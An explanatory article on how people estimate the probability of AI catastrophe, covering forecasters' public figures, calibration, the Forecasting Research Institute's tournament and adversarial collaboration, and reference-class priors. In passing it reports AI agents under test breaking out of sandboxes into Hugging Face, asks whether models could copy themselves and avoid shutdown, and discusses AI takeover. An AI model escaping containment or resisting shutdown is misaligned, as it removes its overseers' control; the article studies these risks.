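# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe: calibration, model uncertainty and standards of evidence

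## What the estimates are and why they are hard to check

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Researchers, executives and forecasters often estimate the probability of this, informally called P(doom). A P(doom) is a credence, or one person's degree of confidence in a claim, and is usually given as a percentage. Publicly stated estimates range from under 1% to over 99%, with people who have spent long careers in the field at both ends.

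In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave a widely reported estimate of the probability that AI will kill all humans. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) His colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned, writing on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied the same evening, 8 September US time, that Coxon was right, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces both posts. The estimate covers the period to 2036 and gives only a lower bound, so it is consistent with a probability of 11% or 60%. Hubinger was also talking about future systems. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell,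 2026) reports that he considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later ones that improve themselves.

Coverage soon dropped some of that detail. Maxwell's headline says 10% rather than "more than 10%". *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* (2026), a French-language fact-check published by Agence Science-Presse that November, attributes the figure to Coxon, whose own post had a shorter deadline and no percentage. In the same exchange, a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, again without a number. The three colleagues agree with each other but used different deadlines and outcomes.

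### The range of public estimates

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is at the low end of the estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes his probability as "effectively zero", citing a 2023 post listed as "<1%". The second description is much broader, since it covers both one in 200 and one in a billion. LeCun has also called any such number a wild guess, but has said that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", a remark quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). That comparison doesn't give a value for either probability. In October 2026 he told a reporter that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), although in the article itself the "zero concerns" are about that year's incidents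 of AI agents going rogue. LeCun gave no time frame for any of these statements.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is at the other end of the range, and sources report his estimate differently. Field cites a 2024 post for 99%, Scribner gives 99.99%, and IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gives 99.9% within the next century. The chance of survival implied by these figures ranges from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a difference that is easy to miss when they are written as percentages.

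The hundred-year deadline for Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate came from his interviewer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks how likely it is that superintelligent AI (AI far better than humans at almost everything) will destroy "all human civilization". Yampolskiy asks, "What's the timeframe?", and Fridman proposes a hundred years. Business Insider's article on the interview reported the 99.9% as a probability of human extinction, so the outcome also changed somewhere between the question and the article. Yampolskiy's estimate is so high because he thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine. On that view, he would put the probability near 100% for almost any long deadline.

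Paul Christiano has defined his terms more carefully than most. He helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human ratings, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks as a private citizen. On 9 November 2026 he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with their own goals control the Earth and humans who want to stop them cannot. He thought it reasonably likely that many people, though not necessarily everyone, would die in such a takeover. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip", but only if development continues as fast as possible.

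A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He was giving an order of magnitude, but the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) presented it as a point estimate.

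Many estimates fall between these extremes. Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports one of the shortest timelines, from the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic.

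| Person | Date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2023 | below 1% | P(doom), undefined | none | none |
| Hubinger | Sept 2026 | above 10% | all humans die | a decade | none |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | one year | none |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | three years | development at full speed |
| Hinton | Aug 2026 | 10–20% | P(doom), undefined | none | none |
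| Jurkovic | Nov 2026 | 50% | "risk to humanity" | 2030 | none |
| Yampolskiy | reported Oct 2026 | 99.9% | extinction | a century | none |

### Why nobody can score them

The usual way to judge forecasters is by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely will happen.

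Suppose two forecasters each answer 200 questions about next year's elections, mergers and court rulings. Each calls 100 of the events 90% likely and the other 100 10% likely. For the first forecaster, 89 of the likely events and 11 of the unlikely ones happen, so she is well calibrated. For the second, the counts are 70 and 30, so he is overconfident. He should say 70% when he says 90%, and his "unlikely" events happen three times as often as he expects. His overconfidence shows only in the totals, because no single outcome can prove a forecast of 90% or 10% wrong.

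A P(doom) does not belong to a large set of similar forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of human extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and 2036 arrives with everyone alive. The first gave that result a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.999. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other, is 0.999 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1 in favour of the second forecaster. An observer who had been undecided between the two should hardly move. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the first forecaster by 100 to 1, but nobody would be left to record it. Formal scoring rules, which grade forecasts by how much probability they put on what happened, have the same problem.

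Some estimates are easier to refute than others. If humanity is still here in a century, that will count about a thousand to one against Yampolskiy's 99.9% compared with a forecast of 0.1%. Jurkovic's 50% can be tested much sooner, but survival to 2030 would count only about two to one against it. Christiano's even odds may never be tested, because they assume development at full speed and he hopes governments will slow it down.

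A second way to check an estimate of an ordinary risk is to compare it with the base rate, which is how often the event happened within a reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. An insurer who doubts an estimate for house fires can count houses and fires. Human extinction through AI has never happened, and there is no agreed reference class for it.

Agence Science-Presse concludes from this that it is impossible to tell whether one expert's estimate is more reliable than another's. That is right if it means the estimates can't be scored directly, but they are not all equally good. A set of estimates can be inconsistent, for instance if someone gives extinction by 2030 a higher probability than extinction by 2100. The arguments behind a number can be weak or strong, and the person who gave it may have a record on other questions. Whether anyone should state a single number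 on such a basis is also unsettled, as Hinton's practice of giving a range and then a disclaimer shows.

### How much of the gap is wording

Some people who say "doom" mean literal extinction, as Scribner points out, and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Academic definitions can be broader still. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in calling any outcome existential if it destroys humanity's long-term potential, including one where people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state. A permanent AI takeover would qualify even if nobody died.

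The choice of outcome can change the estimate a lot. Someone who gives AI takeover a 30% chance and thinks one takeover in three would end in extinction will answer 30% when asked about loss of control and 10% when asked about extinction. If the two answers were attributed to different people, a reader would think they disagreed. Surveys about "catastrophic" harm cover an even broader range of outcomes. Scribner reproduces expert estimates, from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. The estimates are 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Those numbers are alarming, but few people expect false information to cause human extinction.

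Deadlines matter at least as much. One way to compare estimates with different deadlines is to treat the risk as the same every year. On that assumption, a 10% chance per decade becomes 65% over a century, since the chance of getting through ten such decades is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Yampolskiy's 99.9% per century is equivalent to about 50% per decade. The difference between "above 10%" and "99.9%" is therefore much smaller when both are expressed per decade, as above 10% and about 50%, though it is still serious.

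Hardly anyone believes the risk is constant. Many expect it to peak around the arrival of superintelligence and then fall if humanity survives, so the conversion is useful for comparing estimates but is not a forecast. It does show why estimates need a stated deadline. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a critic of AI doom warnings, tells readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. Someone could agree with him and still hold a high P(doom) for 2100.

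Then there are conditions. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom), which they say typically refers to extinction within the 21st century, from p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. (By transformative AI they mean systems that can do every economically valuable task better than people.) If nearly all the danger comes from such systems, the two are linked by a simple product:

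P(doom by a date) ≈ P(transformative AI by that date) × P(doom by that date, given transformative AI)

Two people may agree that transformative AI, if it arrives, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, yet give different estimates of the risk by 2036. If one thinks it is 90% likely to arrive by then and the other thinks 10%, their estimates will be 18% and 2%. They disagree about how fast the technology is moving, and forecasts of this do vary, with Growiec and Prettner collecting arrival dates from 2027 to 2047.

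The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's one-year figure. He gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a year if nobody slows down, and under the same condition he puts takeover at significantly more than 10%. If takeover requires superintelligence first, he must think that superintelligence within the year would lead to takeover within the year more than 30% of the time. That estimate is much more pessimistic than the headline figure, and someone who doubts his timeline would still have to argue against it.

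### What is left once the wording is fixed

Differences in wording do not explain the gap between Hubinger's and LeCun's estimates. Hubinger puts the probability of extinction by 2036 above 10%. LeCun puts the probability of doom below 1%, without giving a deadline or a precise outcome. Extending the deadline or broadening the outcome cannot lower a probability, so if LeCun's credence in doom of any sort at any time is below 1%, his credence in extinction by 2036 must be too. Their estimates of extinction by 2036 would then differ by at least a factor of ten.

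Some of that disagreement must come from beliefs about the facts. Field surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers, and 42% of them agreed that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Anyone who thinks it is far away and beyond existing methods has little reason to share Christiano's worry about the next twelve months. Such beliefs also go out of date quickly, and Field ran his survey before the advances of 2026.

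Other differences look more like differences in standards of evidence, the often unstated rules about which kinds of evidence count, how much they count and which side must prove its case. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their makers had asked and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed, so he treats the episode as evidence about sandboxes. Christiano, speaking about the field's trajectory over the same months, told his audience they had seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. The two could agree on everything that happened and still give different probabilities of catastrophe.

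Some of Field's respondents hinted at such rules. After reading a short text on AI risk, one objected, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another rejected any forecast that extends a trend line. Someone who rejects all such forecasts can accept every data point on a chart of AI progress without changing their credence.

Field leans towards a simpler explanation, that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. In his sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the causation may run the other way, because being worried could lead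 people to read more about the risks. Giving participants readings didn't clearly change their opinions either. That would fit a disagreement about rules, but an excerpt that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test, and only about one in ten of the people he emailed took part.

A better test would take people from the high and low ends of the range of estimates, fix the question in advance and give them far more time to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute attempted this in a 2022 tournament and again in a 2023 collaboration. Researchers need to find out how much of the gap between the two groups comes from different beliefs about the facts, and how much from different rules for handling the same evidence.

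## Two studies that tried to bring the sides together

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. There were 89 experts, mostly on one of the risks in question, and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions resolving within about two years. Over four stages of deliberation, participants estimated the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and written rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share convincing arguments.

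The two groups stayed far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports median probabilities of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The medians for an AI catastrophe of any kind were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the difference was much larger for AI than for nuclear war or disease. The groups' near-term forecasts of the technology were closer. The experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035.

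In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander observed that where clear past data existed, as with global warming, both groups used it and got similar answers. He noticed that they disagreed about things that had never happened before, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their credences in proportion to the evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions too distant for any outcome to embarrass them. As support, they note that the strongest believers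 in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. These believers also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence for this explanation, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only when it surpasses humans would also give ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to explain in the same way why these participants overestimated other people's worry. They may have spent most of their time among people who agreed with them. But a preference for confirming evidence could explain the superforecasters' stubbornness just as well, so it gives no reason to trust one group over the other.

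Even perfect Bayesians might not have converged in four months. A Bayesian multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, and the experts' median of 3% is odds of about 1 to 32. To move from the first to the second, a person would need evidence about eight times more probable if AI will cause extinction than if it won't. An argument they had already heard would not provide that. Two people who disagree about how strong an argument is can also each update correctly, given their own assessment of it, and remain far apart.

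Critics of the tournament had a simpler explanation. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, got the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and chat messages tail off over the months. If the critics were right, better-informed people with more time for the subject should have come closer to agreeing.

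### Eight weeks of argument

FRI tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to establish what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. The eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament and had written good rationales. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers, or generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. A journal version of the report, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

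Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million. The collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break. Unlike Toby Ord's definition, this one excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive and the economy running.

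The skeptics began with a reading list on AI risk, including Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

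| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved about five percentage points closer, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, but the arguments achieved less than this suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI risk. OpenAI's GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking the subject more seriously than these participants had expected. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth had shifted some probability from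 existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which lowers the forecast without making the future look any better, and the sixth gave no explanation. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typo, so the group's median rose while its mean fell.

In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and one person can shift it. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% because influential people had begun to take the risk seriously.

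Recruitment also shaped the result. FRI chose people because they disagreed strongly, so 0.1% and 25% don't represent what superforecasters and AI experts generally believe. The skeptics had already taken part in one persuasion tournament and given estimates below 1%, which probably made them less likely than most people to change their minds. To find worried participants, the organisers started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely, including in the effective altruism community, a movement that aims to do the most good. These recruits may share assumptions that other worried researchers don't.

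The strict definition of existential catastrophe explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When FRI asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned median was 32% and the skeptic median was 1%. These medians differ by a factor of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. So some of the skeptics' confidence came from doubting that anything could kill nearly everyone, but they also thought mass death on a smaller scale was unlikely.

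### How often adversaries change their minds

Few participants in other adversarial collaborations have adopted their opponents' view either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars in 13 projects who had worked with their opponents on disputes such as whether horizontal eye movements improve memory. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and the researchers classed the other 41% of answers as "complicated". They had asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so some who said yes may have meant their opponent. Nobody thought the results favoured the other side's view more than their own, and five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough.

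Leaving out the typo, 15 of the 22 AI forecasters changed their forecasts, or about two-thirds, which is a higher share than in the survey. But that count includes one who went from 21% to 18%, which a psychologist recalling a finished project might not call a shift. The survey also relied on people's own accounts, and everyone who answered had completed or nearly completed a collaboration. The share who changed their minds is probably lower among all scholars who have tried one, including those who gave up.

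A bigger difference is the evidence available to the participants. The scholars in the survey designed studies together, collected data and had to confront the results. Even so, an arbiter of several such projects couldn't remember seeing anyone change their mind entirely. No experiment in 2023 could show the AI forecasters what would happen by 2100. They could exchange arguments for eight weeks and follow the news, and the concerned group cited the news more often than the arguments as a reason for changing their views.

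### Understanding without agreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which critics of the tournament had offered, was that the groups had not spent enough time on each other's arguments or did not understand them. At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side, and compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with the ones its opponents gave for that view.

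The two sides described the arguments similarly. Skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments shouldn't count for much without real examples. Concerned participants attributed the same points to them. Skeptics could explain the concerned participants' arguments that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, that AI had improved faster than most people predicted, and that competition gives developers reasons to be careless.

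Skeptics cited precaution as one of the best arguments for worry far more often than the concerned group did. They argued that people should be very careful with anything that could be so dangerous, even if disaster is unlikely. That is a good reason to act, but someone can accept it completely and leave their probability at 0.1%. Several skeptics already considered their own low numbers alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The concerned group was mostly arguing that the probability itself is high.

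Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the critics' explanation in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate. A person can repeat an opponent's argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it compelling, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. The concerned group also spent less than half as many hours on the project as the skeptics. But the participants knew the arguments far better than most of the public does, and they still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

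### What the years to 2030 could settle

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, their forecasts should converge when both assume the same event, such as AI becoming able to improve itself by 2030.

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick answers, with a few more for longer study. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. No single question accounted for much of the disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

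Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the near-term indicators they examined don't explain most of the disagreement. That seems right for each indicator on its own, but the study could not show how much they explain together, because FRI never asked participants how they would react if several surprising things happened. A run of surprises might change someone's view much more than any one of them would.

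Arithmetic also limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their mind. A consistent forecaster's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Suppose a skeptic's credence is 0.1% and they think there is a 10% chance it will be 1% by 2030. That possibility alone accounts for the whole 0.1% (10% of 1%), so their credence would have to be zero in every other case. They can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1% or higher. A skeptic with a very low forecast can therefore expect only a small change from the answer to any question, even if that answer turns out to matter a great deal.

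### The next thousand years

Both groups expected AI to become very capable this century, so their disagreement had some other source. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of harms that AI might cause over a longer period, whether through misuse, accident or misaligned goals. These included extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median estimate of the chance of at least one of these over the next thousand years was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the skeptics, though the two groups expected the harm at very different times.

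| When one of the harms first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' three periods add up to nearly 40% rather than 30%. The figures are medians of separate answers, which don't have to add up.)

The survey changed both the outcome and the deadline. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the final medians of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 170. With the same deadline and the broader set of harms, they are 35% and 7.6%, a factor of less than five. Extending the period to a thousand years brings the factor down to 1.3. By this measure, most of the agreement comes from counting lesser harms. In percentage points, however, the broader outcome widens the gap from 20 points to 27, and only the longer period narrows it,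 to 10. The skeptics did not think AI was safe, and a question about extinction this century would have missed most of what worried them.

The groups disagreed most about whether AI systems would cause harm without a human directing them to. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the skeptics' was 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI, the medians were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. Skeptics thought misuse was more likely to cause a large fall in well-being than the concerned group did, at 4% against 2%. They also gave a 20.4% chance, against the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, for reasons such as cost or deliberate restraint.

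FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom, out of eleven, said never. Not everyone thought displacement would be bad. The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting it to come more than three centuries after powerful AI. Some important tasks might still need humans long after AI could do most of them, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and companies and governments tend to adopt new technology slowly.

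Rosenberg and colleagues find substantial evidence that disagreement shrinks over these longer periods and broader harms. They trace what remains to factual disagreements about how soon AI will far exceed humans in everything, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. But the groups knew each other's arguments and still gave dates for the end of human control that were four centuries apart, which leaves open why the same considerations led them to such different dates. No one has a record of accuracy at this range either. Most research on forecasting skill covers geopolitical questions up to two years ahead, and the work that Rosenberg and colleagues cite on periods of up to 25 years found that accuracy had dropped a lot by then.

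### Different ideas of good evidence

The remaining explanation was that the groups disagree about matters broader than AI, including which kinds of evidence are reliable. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are. Each side was comparing AI with a different set of past cases.

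They also differed in how far they trusted theory. Skeptics tended to doubt that anyone can predict a complex world by reasoning through many steps, however sensible each step looks. One, whom the researchers call Blake, told an opponent that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Another, Gus, was wary of thought experiments because he had discussed so many at college. To change their minds, the skeptics would need a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments, and some denied that the argument for AI risk needed many steps. One of them, Wesley, argued that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seem to be making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

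This made for frustrating conversations. Skeptics who asked exactly how AI would kill everyone did not always get a specific answer. Concerned participants who asked which step of the argument was wrong often heard that the long-term future is hard to predict. That reply is reasonable if a theoretical argument deserves little weight until it is supported, but evasive if the argument stands until someone refutes it. The groups also disagreed about whose change of mind would count as evidence, and each paid more attention to people who reasoned as it did.

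All of this comes from forum comments, recorded calls and the closing survey. Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure anyone's standards of evidence, and they say a detailed analysis was beyond the scope of the project. They did not, for example, give both groups a theoretical argument about some other subject and compare how much weight each group gave it. So we can't tell from the study how large the difference is, or whether it existed before the participants formed their views on AI. Someone who thinks AI extinction very unlikely for other reasons will be inclined to say that theoretical arguments for it are unreliable.

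Rosenberg and colleagues also see the failure to converge as evidence of a deeper disagreement. They reason that if the groups differed only about facts concerning AI, people would change their minds when they learned new ones. But they acknowledge that participants got little new evidence about the future of AI from discussions and online comments. Three concerned participants did lower their forecasts in response to new evidence from outside the study, as people do when at least part of their disagreement is about facts.

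A single difference between the two camps also can't explain the spread within each. The skeptics' initial forecasts ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of 30 million, even though most of them were superforecasters and all had taken part in the same tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may all play a part. They propose studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether that trust is associated with better or worse forecasts.

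## Choosing a starting point: reference classes and the burden of proof

The two groups in the 2023 collaboration compared AI with different past cases, so they started from different probabilities. A prior is the credence someone holds before considering the evidence specific to a case, and people usually get one from a base rate. If 3 in 1,000 houses in a city catch fire each year, someone who knows only that a house is in that city should start at 0.3%. Suppose they learn that the house has old wiring, which is four times as common in houses that burn as in houses that don't. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the probability from 0.3% to about 1.2%.

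But the house also belongs to the classes of wooden houses, houses with smoke alarms and houses owned by smokers, each with its own base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many treat it as a flaw in frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations face versions of it, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's credence. So calling a P(doom) a personal credence doesn't avoid the problem, because the person still needs a reason to start at one number rather than another.

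Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequentist, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer can follow this advice for a wooden house with old wiring, because there are plenty of similar houses. For extinction caused by AI, the narrow classes are empty, and the classes with good statistics consist almost entirely of cases without AI.

### Three thousand centuries of survival

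The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans, from Morocco, are about 315,000 years old, so humanity has survived for some 3,000 centuries. Dividing zero extinctions by 3,000 gives a probability of zero, which can't be right, because species do die out. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases, the rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

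(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no extinctions in 3,000 centuries, this is 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03% for the next century.

The rule assumes that each century carries the same unknown chance of extinction, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before we look at the record. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − p)^n, so a long record makes high values of p very unlikely. If p were 1%, the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would be about 1 in 12 trillion. Averaging p over the values that remain plausible gives Laplace's formula. Treating all values as equally likely is odd, because it implies a 50% chance of extinction in the first century, but the assumption matters little with so much data. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.017%.

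The choice of when to start counting matters far more. The table applies Laplace's rule to four records, counted in years.

| Record of survival | Length | Probability of extinction in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 0.005% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 0.03% |
| Since the start of farming | 12,000 years | 0.8% |
| Since the first nuclear explosion | 81 years | 55% |

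The 55% comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, which 81 years of data can barely correct, so it isn't evidence that nuclear weapons are that dangerous. The longer records contain more data, but nearly all of their years passed without any technology that could plausibly have killed everyone.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) examines which constant extinction rates are compatible with 200,000 years of human survival, instead of using Laplace's rule. It concludes that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. These limits are about 0.11% and 0.7% per century, and the 0.03% from Laplace's rule is well below both.

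The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how different newer risks can be with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been at least 0.03%, as much as Laplace's rule gives for a whole century.

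A sceptic who starts from 0.03% must therefore also assume that AI resembles the dangers humanity has already survived. This assumption has some support, since those 3,000 centuries included many new technologies, such as farming, gunpowder and the steam engine, but none of these was more capable than the people who made it.

### Whether survivors can trust the record

Some researchers doubt that humanity's survival so far shows even natural risks to be low. Only a species that has survived can examine its own history, so it will find a record of survival whether the danger was small or its ancestors were lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers.

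In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that humanity survives, and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors looking back will find eruptions in about 9% of periods (5 out of 55), although the true rate is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions were always fatal, anyone looking back would find none, whatever the true rate.

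Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects multiplying the observed rate by 5.5. In a world that dangerous, hardly anyone would survive for long, so a long record of survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. This evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the correction would raise it. People can therefore use the observed rate uncorrected, just as they would infer a 9% chance of heads from a coin that landed heads in 9% of a great many tosses.

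He adds a thought experiment about Jill, a Martian whose planet has no extinction risk. Jill uses Earth's geological record to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt there. Selection can't bias her estimate, because she would have been there to observe a dead Earth too. Jack, a human, has the same record and knows the same facts about both planets. He also knows that he is Jack, but this is equally probable at every eruption rate, so he should reach the same estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, also concludes that the simple historical estimate is probably fine, though its author worries about disagreeing with so many smart people.

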